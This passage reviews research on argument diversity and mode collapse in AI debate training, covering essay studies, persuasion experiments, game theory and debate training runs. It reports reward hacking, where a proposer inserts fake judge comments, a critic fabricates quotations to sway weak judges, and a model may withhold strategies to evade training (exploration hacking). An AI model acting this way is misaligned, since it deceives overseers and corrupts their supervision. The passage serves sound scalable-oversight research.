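$$U_m(G) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} \binom{|G|-1-d_i}{m-1} \Big/ \binom{|G|-1}{m-1}$$

If two of nine writers make the same argument, each counts as half unique at $m = 5$, because half of the samples that include one writer leave out the other.

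| Unique rate (%) | People | Models, given only the question | Models, asked for varied essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3 | 3.4 | 45 to 82 |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6 | 18.4 | – |
| Supporting points, New York Times | 41.0 | 9.1 | 22.9 |
| Supporting points, Boston Review | 42.2 | 16.3 | – |

One question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument, while others wrote about religious purification or about how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

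The 3.4% figure exaggerates the contrast because each person counts as an individual, whereas Kim and colleagues sampled each model several times and kept one representative main argument. If five towns had the same mix of opinions, with 30% of residents favouring one argument and no other argument as popular, the most common argument would be the same in every town even though the residents disagreed widely. The 3.4% therefore shows that different models' typical answers match, but a single model's answers could still vary considerably.

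The last column of the table is a better guide to within-question diversity, at least when the prompt asks for it. Each model was told to write a set of essays in one go and make them as different as possible. The unique rate for main arguments within a set ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini, which is above the human rate. But a typical model covered only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. The five models together covered 98.1% of the arguments made by several people and 67.8% of those made by only one. The models also made many arguments that no human writer had made, which isn't necessarily a fault, since nine writers are unlikely to think of every argument on a question.

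The supporting points are more relevant to debate, where a debater often has a fixed side and can choose only how to defend it. For the New York Times comparison, Kim and colleagues used 16 debates in which at least three people and all five models shared a main argument. People more often supported it with a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, while models more often cited unnamed research or recommended something balanced and general. The models' essays also had a more regular structure. They moved straight from a supporting paragraph to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people.

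Some of these essays may have been in the models' training data, but the gap remained in the six most recent Boston Review forums, where the unique rates were 84.0% for people and 35.6% for models.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether automatic evaluators score common arguments higher. In 102 debates, they compared essays whose main argument someone else had also made with essays whose main argument was unique. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on human preferences, gave the shared arguments higher scores in 74.7% of debates when people had written the essays and in 72.3% when models had. A second reward model, ArmoRM, did so in about two thirds of debates. If developers train a policy on rewards like these, the target distribution will favour common arguments whichever direction of the KL they use. Common arguments might be better on average, and an evaluator of argument quality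 also scored them higher, though by a smaller margin.

### Effects of training on human feedback

Comparing commercial models with people cannot separate the effect of reward training from that of everything else that shaped the models. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, came closer by comparing two models from the same family. They hired 38 writers to produce 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3, a base model, and a third with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. On request, the model offered five ways to continue the text. The writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either model, and each model wrote about a third of the text in the essays it was used for.

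Padmakumar and He had another model summarise every essay as a list of key points, then grouped similar points together. At one setting of the grouping threshold, 79.2% of the points were unique when people wrote alone, 77.9% when they wrote with GPT-3 and 73.8% when they wrote with InstructGPT. Only the drop with InstructGPT was statistically significant. The writers' own contributions did not become more alike, so the loss came from the text that InstructGPT added. The average overlap among its five suggestions was also higher, at 0.20 compared with 0.11 for GPT-3.

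Kirk and colleagues studied the stages of training separately, but they used summaries of Reddit posts rather than arguments. They started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning for the task, and trained it further with RLHF and a reverse KL penalty. They then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They measured within-question diversity by scoring each set of 16 and averaging the results, and across-question diversity by scoring a collection made up of one summary of each post.

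RLHF greatly reduced within-question diversity in both word sequences and embeddings. Across-question diversity fell much less. When Kirk and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, across-question diversity stayed about the same or rose, so the reward model alone cannot explain its fall under RLHF.

They also tried a heavier KL penalty, expecting it to preserve variety, but within-question diversity fell further. When the penalty's weight, β, is very large, the optimal policy is the supervised model, which was the more varied of the two. The extra loss is therefore more likely to come from how the policy was trained than from the optimum it was trained toward, though diversity need not rise steadily with β even at the optimum.

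*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

None of this work isolates the effect of KL direction. Kirk and colleagues used reverse KL in all their RLHF runs, and the essay studies compared finished models that differed in many other ways. The SQL experiment comes closer because it measured answer styles after training with each direction, but it did not involve persuasion.

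### How the measures can mislead

The simplest measure divides the number of distinct *n-grams*, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words, by the total number. Suppose a critic of the sorting program writes "The program fails on lists that are empty" and then "Give the function nothing to sort and it throws an error". With $n = 2$, the sentences have no n-grams in common, so their diversity score is 17 out of 17, although they make the same objection. If the second sentence is instead "The program fails on lists that are long", the critic has found another bug, but the score drops to 8 out of 14.

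Length also distorts the count, because long texts repeat more word sequences. Kirk and colleagues used an adjusted count to correct for this, but none of their measures showed a meaningful difference between models that follow general instructions. They suspect that the measures don't suit such long outputs.

Embedding distance handles rewording better, since two phrasings of one objection should have similar embeddings. But an embedding also reflects a text's subject and tone, not just its claims. Two different objections to the same program may therefore have similar embeddings if both are written in the same step-by-step style. A single objection may also look like two different ones if it is stated calmly in one text and angrily in another.

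One measure of diversity uses a *natural language inference* model, which judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A set of outputs counts as more diverse if it contains more contradictions and fewer implications. On this measure, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. The measure suits debate poorly because sound objections do not contradict each other, so a critic who finds five real bugs could score lower than one who invents complaints that contradict each other.

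Coding the arguments, as Kim and colleagues did, is the most direct way to count points, but it requires deciding when two points are the same. Their judge model agreed with two human annotators on 69% and 63% of pairs when there were four degrees of overlap, and with each of them on 93% when there were only two categories. The share of unique points also depends heavily on how similar two points must be to count as the same. For Padmakumar and He's essays by unaided writers, it is 98.2% at the strictest setting and 54.3% at the loosest. The InstructGPT group had the lowest share at every setting, so a comparison between groups can still hold, but a single percentage means little by itself.

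Measures of variety can also move in opposite directions after the same training. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an evaluation in which instruction tuning made vocabulary more varied but sentence structure and meaning less varied. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* finds that both vocabulary and sentence structure become less varied after preference tuning. It proposes counting only the variety among outputs that are good enough to use. By that measure, a critic that raises four different sound objections would score higher than one that raises ten different objections, only two of them sound. This seems the right measure for debate, provided someone can tell which objections are sound.

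### Whether persuasion rewards one style

If one style of argument persuades people best, training a model to persuade should move it towards that style. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In these experiments, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues, mostly in live conversation. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after.

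Each model received one of eight prompts at random. A prompt to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points compared with a control group, while a prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than using facts. Because the researchers assigned the prompts, these results are evidence about which style persuades people, but they don't show that a model would arrive at that style on its own.

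Still, the gap would be large enough to matter in training. If a developer used the change in opinion, rescaled to 0–1, as the reward, the two styles' rewards would differ by about 0.023. With a reverse KL penalty at β = 0.001, that difference is enough to make the factual style about ten billion times as common as an unguided style that was equally common before training.

The researchers also trained models to persuade, in two ways. Fine-tuning Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. In the second method, the Llama model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and a reward model chose one by predicting how much each would change the listener's opinion. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and added about one factual claim per conversation.

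Choosing among replies can narrow a model's style without any KL term. If each reply is chosen from 12 candidates, 10% of candidates are emphatic, and the reward model always ranks those highest, 72% of the chosen replies will be emphatic, because that is how often a set of 12 contains at least one. Hackenburg and colleagues found a smaller gain, about 0.6 points, for models that their developers had already trained extensively. They suggest that these models' replies were too consistent to offer much choice. But they did not report how varied the chosen replies were, and fine-tuning on good conversations differs from selecting replies in far more than the direction of a KL, so comparing the two methods cannot show which direction preserves variety.

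Across prompts, the correlation between persuasion and the number of factual claims averaged 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. This doesn't establish that the claims caused the persuasion, because the researchers randomized the prompts but not the number of claims, and a prompt can change a conversation in other ways. More persuasive conditions were also often less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when prompted for facts and 78% of the time under other prompts. Selection by the reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised it by 4.9. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than a source of persuasion.

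The same style did well against human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the three on political opinions, they prompted the AI to provide information. The AI beat ordinary participants by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, elite competitive debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. In the fourth, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

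To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The AI's advantage therefore depended on how much it could write, but the experiment doesn't show that the claims themselves were responsible, because the limit changed length, speed and number of claims together. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims was correlated with persuasive effect and accounted for 89% of its variation. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

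The AI used fewer intensifying words than people did, and also fewer hedges, so emphasis did not explain its success. If these participants had judged the debater in the running example, its emphatic style might not have earned the highest reward. A language model judge could score styles quite differently.

These results suggest that training for persuasion could narrow style while increasing the number of points. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener finds convincing. In either case, a persuader would benefit from making varied points. But listeners might also treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, and then padding would work as well as substance. Listeners in the study were poor at telling padding from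 substance. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The factual persuaders also argued very differently from the essay writers in Kim and colleagues' study, although several came from the same model families. Models given only a question tended to write hedged generalities, while those prompted for information made dozens of specific claims. A model's default style is therefore a poor guide to the styles it can still produce, and a debater that always argues in one way may need only a different prompt to argue in another.

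## When a debate needs varied counterarguments in theory

The argument that mode collapse weakens debate has four premises:

1. Training on the judge's verdicts leaves the critic with one kind of counterargument.
2. Such a critic misses flaws that a more varied critic would expose.
3. The judge does not notice those flaws without help.
4. The proposer therefore keeps earning rewards for flawed answers, and training does not remove them.

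If all four premises hold, the judge supervises the stronger model less well than it would with a varied critic. Only experiments can show whether training narrows a critic. The premise that the judge needs help is close to an assumption of debate. Probability and game theory can test the other two premises, that a narrow critic misses more flaws and that the proposer benefits from this.

### How many flaws a narrow critic misses

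Suppose a flawed sorting program has exactly one of four equally likely flaws: it crashes on an empty list, loses duplicates, misplaces negative numbers, or takes far too long on long lists. Suppose also that the critic doesn't read the program. If the critic always alleges a crash on the empty list, it is right 25% of the time, and sampling eight critiques instead of one does not help. If it picks a flaw at random each time, it names the right one at least once in eight tries with probability $1 - 0.75^8 \approx 0.90$.

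More generally, let $w_i$ be the share of flaws that are of type $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that a critique alleges that type. The chance of naming the flaw in $n$ tries is

$$\sum_i w_i \left[1 - (1 - q_i)^n\right]$$

With one try and four equally common flaws, a critic has a 25% chance of finding the flaw whatever mixture it uses, so variety doesn't help. Variety can even hurt when one flaw is more common than the others. If 70% of the flaws are crashes on the empty list, a critic that always alleges a crash finds 70% of flaws in one try, while one that guesses at random finds 25%. With several tries, partial collapse is nearly as bad as complete collapse. A critic that alleges a crash 97% of the time and each of the other flaws 1% of the time finds only 31% of equally common flaws in eight tries.

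A critic that reads the program and names its actual flaw succeeds in one try. It gives the same critique each time it sees that program, but its critiques vary widely across programs with different flaws. Collapse is harmful when the critic ignores the program and gives the same critique to all of them. Detecting this requires comparing critiques of programs with different flaws, because both critics repeat themselves on a single program.

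Most critics would fall somewhere in between. Suppose a critic reads the program and correctly concludes that one flaw has a 70% chance of being the real one and each of three others has a 10% chance. If it always names its best guess, it is right 70% of the time, however many critiques it writes. If it samples from its beliefs, a single critique names the real flaw only 52% of the time, but at least one of eight does so 87% of the time. When each debate contains one critique, training on the verdict rightly favours the best guess. The lost variety matters only if somebody wants to draw several critiques of the same answer.

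A critic can report all four flaws in the same style, so none of these figures depends on style. A narrow style does harm when it rules out certain points. An emphatic critic may name the right flaw but never give the judge an input on which the program fails. A critic that can argue only step by step may struggle to convey knowledge that comes from having seen many examples, because such knowledge is hard to set out as a chain of reasoning. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect this to be a particular problem in AI research, where "research taste" may be hard to defend deductively.

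### When one best reply is enough

In Irving and colleagues' basic game, the players take turns and each sees everything said so far. Take a debate of two statements, in which the proposer gives an answer $x$ and the critic gives a reply $y$. Let $H(x, y)$ be 1 if the judge then accepts the answer and 0 if not. The answer survives only if

$$H(x, y) = 1 \quad \text{for every possible reply } y$$

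The critic therefore needs only one reply that makes $H$ zero. An ideal critic can be deterministic, as long as its reply depends on the answer. In longer debates, the same reasoning applies backwards from the last statement.

Irving and colleagues conclude that optimal play follows a single line of argument. If a debater proposes Alaska for a holiday, then switches to Hawaii after the opponent argues for Bali, the debater has conceded that Bali beats Alaska and should lose. They also want one exposed flaw to be enough for the judge to rule against the opponent, even if the opponent made several arguments. In competitive debating, by contrast, debaters lose credit for leaving any argument unanswered.

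One of their examples is a dispute over how many primes are below some limit. Suppose Alice says there are 26 below 100, when there are really 25. She must then say how many are below 50, and she correctly says 15. This commits her to 11 in the upper half, where there are only 10, so Bob challenges that half. Alice then divides that range, Bob challenges one part, and so on. After at most seven challenges, they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 91, and the judge only has to check that 91 is 7 × 13.

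Bob only chooses which of two halves to challenge, and he uses the same words each time. He would count as collapsed by any measure of style, yet he plays perfectly. He would lose if he always challenged the lower half.

A single reply may not be enough to refute an answer that rests on many pieces of weak evidence. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, discrediting one study will not usually change the majority. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the evidence can be combined by something as simple as addition, but are unsure about harder cases. In those cases, a critic might have to make several different points in the same critique.

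### When the critic has to be unpredictable

The case for a single best reply depends on the critic seeing the proposer's move before it replies. Irving and colleagues also consider simultaneous statements, which would remove any advantage from speaking first or second. The solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, and it may require players to choose at random. Irving and colleagues note that limited computing power can have a similar effect even when nothing is hidden. For example, a critic may have access to all 50,000 lines of a program but only have time to examine one module.

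Suppose, as in hide-and-seek, the proposer puts a flaw in one of four modules and the critic can check only one. If the critic always checks the first module, the proposer puts the flaw elsewhere and the critic never finds it. If the critic chooses at random, it finds the flaw 25% of the time wherever the proposer puts it, and no other strategy guarantees more. The fixed critic also scored 25% when flaws fell evenly across the types. Randomness helps here because the proposer can respond to the critic's habits.

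Equal shares are not always the best mixture, though. Suppose the judge accepts a valid objection to module $i$ with probability $a_i$, and the critic checks that module with probability $q_i$. The proposer will choose the module with the smallest product $q_i a_i$, so the critic does best to make all the products equal:

$$q_i = \frac{1/a_i}{\sum_j 1/a_j}$$

The critic should most often raise the objection that the judge is least likely to accept. For example, if the judge accepts 90% of valid objections to three of the modules but only 30% of those to the fourth, whose code is hard to follow, the critic should check the fourth module half of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. It then wins 15% of debates wherever the flaw is, while checking all four equally often would guarantee only 7.5%.

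Reward training initially pushes the critic in the opposite direction. While flaws are still spread evenly across the modules, the critic wins 7.5% of debates when it checks the fourth module and 22.5% when it checks any other. Training therefore teaches the critic to neglect the fourth module, and the proposer can then move its flaws there.

Even a critic that reached the right mixture might not stay there. At the equilibrium, it earns the same average reward from every module it checks, so it loses nothing by changing how often it checks each one until the proposer takes advantage. The two could keep shifting from module to module in response to each other.

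One remedy is to give the critic more information by letting each debater see the other's internal activations, as Irving and colleagues suggest. They expect this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. It wouldn't expose a flaw that both the proposer and the critic had missed.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) recommends updating the critic several times for every update to the proposer. The proposer then always trains against something close to the best reply to its current strategy. If the proposer moves its flaws to the fourth module, the critic can shift its objections there before the proposer's next update. The critic can concentrate on one objection at a time, provided it still samples the others often enough to learn when to switch.

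### What a narrow critic does to the proposer

In the hide-and-seek game, the proposer must include a flaw, but a real proposer can also give a correct answer. Suppose that before training, the proposer writes a correct program 60% of the time and a program with one of the four flaws 40% of the time, 10% for each flaw. The judge accepts a program unless the critic names its actual flaw. If the critic can name all four, only correct programs earn a reward, and with a small β the best policy is correct almost all the time.

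If the critic can only allege a crash on the empty list, programs with the other three flaws earn the same reward as correct ones. The optimum under a KL penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions, so the proposer ends up correct $60/90 \approx 67\%$ of the time. Training has removed one flaw without making the other three more common relative to correct programs.

The flaws that the critic misses can take over only if flawed programs get more reward than correct ones. This could happen if the flawed programs are shorter and look cleaner, or if the judge wrongly rejects correct programs that seem complicated. With a small β, even a slight advantage would be enough. A collapsed critic therefore makes debate training less effective in the ordinary case, and actively harmful if the judge also happens to prefer some of the flaws.

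### Rare objections and exploration during training

Variety is probably most valuable early in training, before the critic has learned which objections work. An objection that would win every time but appears in one critique in 1,000 takes 1,000 critiques on average to appear once. If the critic narrows its range of objections before then, it never learns that this one works. Even after the objection appears, training makes it common only if it wins more often than the critic's usual objections, because equal rewards never make a rare answer more common. Once it is common, the critic can use it wherever it applies and no longer needs to try alternatives.

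How a debate is scored affects how much the debaters experiment. Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight. If only winning counts, a gamble makes sense even if it lowers the expected score. In a debate, the gamble could be a subtle objection with a small chance of proving important, or a lie. Irving and colleagues suggest that a judge who gives graded scores could discourage gambles that do worse on average, though this would presumably discourage some useful experiments too.

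Buhl and colleagues make exploration an explicit condition of their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their case covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. One of its four main claims is that debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other strategy. Training can instead settle in a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help but a very different strategy would. This could easily happen to a critic that no longer produces a winning objection. Buhl and colleagues offer diminishing returns from training as evidence of a local equilibrium, but these would not show whether better objections remained untried.

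Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training cannot reinforce it. A debater might withhold good counterarguments that it doesn't want people to know about. The safety case therefore requires evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards, and Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to get it. They call their view that exploration hacking is the main danger mostly a hunch, and they have no good evidence that training won't simply get stuck. Ordinary mode collapse would leave the same gap in the argument, even though it involves no intent to deceive.

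The safety case allows the trained critic to give a single reply instead of varied ones, provided that training has compared that reply with the alternatives. It compares debate with an ideal process that shows a judge the full tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. This process is impossible to run in practice, but one debate can replace it if the debaters choose the strongest path through the tree.

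One test that Buhl and colleagues propose is to freeze one debater, train its opponent further and see whether the frozen debater's reward falls. This could also reveal missing objections. If a frozen proposer's reward drops sharply against a retrained critic, the old critic was missing something. The retrained critic should preferably start from an earlier or separately trained model, because training a collapsed critic further may never produce the missing objection.

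### Flaws that neither debater can find

Variety helps only if some available critique points to the flaw. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that this condition can fail (*Debate update*). They had people debate physics questions, with one side defending a wrong answer, and the dishonest side could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

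The dishonest debater builds such an argument by picking a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that this claim is true and implies their answer, then defend the claim with another one chosen and argued in the same way. After many rounds, they either are defending something true or have accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

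The coverage formula shows that variety can do little here. A critic that challenges eight of 1,000 steps at random has a 0.8% chance of finding a single wrong step, and a 57% chance of finding at least one if 100 are wrong. Barnes and Christiano similarly conclude that one can trust an argument only when a random search would have found a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it stays sound unless many steps fail.

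The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because long honest arguments can look like dishonest ones. One honest physics argument already contained about 30 claims when Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of it. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, and Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

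Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with *prover-estimator debate*, in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, assigns probabilities to them. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then divides that subclaim, and the process repeats. In each round, she earns a reward if she correctly predicted how Bob's new estimates would differ from his previous one. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

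Suppose Alice's claim is false because exactly one of the four subclaims it depends on is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob says that one of the four is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives the whole claim a probability of zero and each subclaim a probability of 75%. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 75% is too low. If a human judge settles the question at once, she gains 0.25 when the subclaim is true, which happens three times out of four, and loses 0.75 when it is false, so she gains nothing on average. If her whole claim were true and Bob bluffed with the same numbers, she would gain 0.25 every time.

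Bob makes no counterarguments, so he doesn't need a variety of them, but he does need accurate estimates of his own uncertainty. Alice now has to respond to Bob. In the proof that an honest Alice can win, she always continues with the subclaim for which Bob's probability is furthest from the truth. If she always continued with the first subclaim, Bob could misstate the probabilities of the others without penalty.

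The guarantee requires *stability*, which limits how much the probability of error can grow from subclaims to the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of a drug that two thirds of studies support, ρ is 4. They corrected the definition of stability in July 2026, after finding an error in their main theorem.

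Stability also determines how long training takes to produce a useful signal. If a critic picks one of $q$ subclaims at random at each of $d$ levels, catching a single flaw takes about $q^d$ debates. Prover-estimator debate takes on the order of $\rho^d$. With six subclaims, four levels and $\rho = 4$, it takes about 256 debates instead of 1,296. But if the conclusion holds only when all six subclaims are true, any one error can overturn it, so $\rho$ is 6 and the advantage disappears. The theorem's bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about 262,000 for six subclaims.

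The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is safe but not very useful. It is also unclear whether models can learn to play this way, since *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports degenerate strategies in small models trained on the protocol.

### The cost of variety to the judge

Every additional objection also gives the judge another chance to be misled. Suppose 60% of answers are correct and the rest have one of the four flaws, each equally likely. The judge always recognises a valid objection but sometimes accepts a false one, and rejects an answer after accepting any objection to it. If the judge's mistakes are independent, its accuracy is:

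| Chance of accepting a false objection | Critic makes the same objection every time | Critic makes all four objections every time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.5% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 64.0% | 64.6% |
| 30% | 61.0% | 54.4% |

With a careful judge, the varied critic is far better. At an error rate of 20%, the benefit almost disappears. At 30%, the varied critic is worse than no critic, because a judge would be right 60% of the time by accepting every answer. If anything, these figures overstate the benefit of variety, because they assume the judge never overlooks a valid objection among three false ones.

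Elasky and colleagues found that a careful judge is crucial. Debate gave significantly better results than consultancy in three of the five debater-judge pairings they tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate had no effect in the other two, where the share of answers the judge verified fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken. The judge treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself instead of checking it, and such a judge would treat additional objections the same way.

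If the result in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) holds more widely, human judges may benefit more from a varied critic than do the weak models that often replace them in training.

Length limits also make it harder to raise varied objections. Kenton and colleagues found that limits of up to 150 words kept the critic from exploiting the judge, but they acknowledge that such limits can leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Four objections in 150 words would get fewer than 40 words each. Irving and colleagues' rule that one exposed flaw is enough also discourages a critic from adding a weak objection to a strong one, because the weak one gives the proposer something easy to refute. They worry that judges may not follow the rule and may keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that another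 point was misleading.

A critic could instead draft several objections privately and show the judge only one. This keeps the judge's task small, but it requires a way to choose among the drafts. For the critic whose best guess is right 70% of the time, choosing perfectly among eight sampled drafts would raise its success rate to 87%, while choosing at random would lower it to 52%. Without a good way to choose, the critic would do better to give its best guess.

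## Debate training runs and the argument styles they produced

Several teams have trained models on a judge's verdicts, and most of the models settled into recognisable habits of argument. Some habits gave the judge useful information, while others exploited its weaknesses. The experiments differ in whether the model faced an opponent, who spoke last and how capable the judge was, so comparing them gives some idea of where the habits come from.

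### Mathematics with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run, where they rewarded correct answers directly.

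In the baseline, a proposer wrote a solution and the judge accepted or rejected it, with no critic involved. The reward kept rising, but accuracy rose at first and then fell. The proposer had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60% of the way through. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

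The proposer used the same device whatever the problem was, so its style had narrowed across questions. The mathematics around that device could still have varied a good deal, and the 90% figure doesn't measure that.

A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests why such a device spreads so widely. They trained on only a fifth of the problems and compared the rewards on those problems with the rewards on new ones. The gap widened a lot when they rewarded correct answers, but only a little when they rewarded the judge's approval. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a trick that the proposer learns on one problem will also work on others.

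In the debate runs, a critic read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge decided. Adding the critic raised the proposer's peak accuracy:

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but they admit this is overconfident because they counted several solutions to the same problem as independent.

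They consider it more important that accuracy under debate stayed near its peak instead of declining, because nobody could tell when to stop the baseline run on a task without known answers. They also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is more informative than the share of correct verdicts. If 73% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 73% of the time, but its verdicts don't help distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The correlation fell steadily in the baseline and held up for much longer in debate.

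The debate runs used a learning rate a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer, so slower training could have delayed judge exploitation even if the critic contributed nothing. Preliminary debates with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, which suggests that training the critic mattered, but Kenton and colleagues give these runs much less attention than the main ones.

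They also tried imposing a style without a critic by requiring the proposer to write in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the baseline.

### What the critic learned to write

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. The default prompt told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, while an alternative prompt told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution. Kenton and colleagues found the same adversarial behaviour after training with either prompt. Some debate designs do not allow debaters to concede at all. For example, the prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tells each debater to defend its assigned statement to the end.

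The critic is rewarded when the judge rejects a solution, which is enough to explain why concessions disappeared. Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution 95% of the time after a concession and 85% of the time after a quibble. Conceding then earns the critic an average reward of 0.05, and quibbling earns 0.15. If the critic originally did each half of the time, the best policy under a reverse KL penalty with β = 0.01 would concede about 0.005% of the time. Under a forward KL penalty with the same β, it would still concede only about 5% of the time.

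The trained critic had two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or claims that the proposer had failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

A critic with two strategies can still make more than two objections. In one debate that Kenton and colleagues published, the critic correctly objected that the proposer's minimum relied on a value that the variables could never reach. In another, it attacked a correct solution over a special case that the proposer had already handled properly. Both times the critic claimed to have found the single decisive error, as the prompt had asked, but it made quite different points. The researchers identified the two strategies through a partly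 automated reading of the transcripts, which describes the critic's habits but does not measure how varied its objections were.

The word limit was essential to these results. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues add in a separate post that accuracy collapsed in those runs. To prevent this, they set a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized the critic in proportion to any excess. The limit applied only to text the judge could read, so the critic could still reason privately at any length.

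The debate runs reached similar peak accuracy under all three word limits. At 150 words, though, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. According to the post, which describes this more openly than the paper does, the critiques contained specific objections but also many superficial attempts at persuasion, such as capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead players to exploit current judges unless the players are restrained in some way.

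They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Its valid objections were almost all about copying errors. The policy and the type of problem had not changed, so the critic's style depended heavily on what the judge could check.

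When the proposer could answer the critique, the weakened judge's verdicts followed the truth more closely, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no rebuttal. But the rebuttals became emphatic and accusatory. The proposer's first answers improved while both sides' later arguments got worse, so argument quality is a poor guide to how well the training is working.

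### Cross-play between checkpoints

A win rate can stay steady while both players improve. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics against opponents from 5% of the run earlier or later, in the version with a 100-word limit. Later critics did better against the same proposer only during about the first 25% of training, while later proposers won more often against the same critic during roughly the first 40%. After that, neither side showed consistent progress, and there was no clear cycling.

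Late in training, the matches showed no tendency for each new critic to do better against the proposer it had just trained with. That pattern would be expected if the proposer kept shifting to new flaws and the critic kept adapting to them, so its absence eases that theoretical worry.

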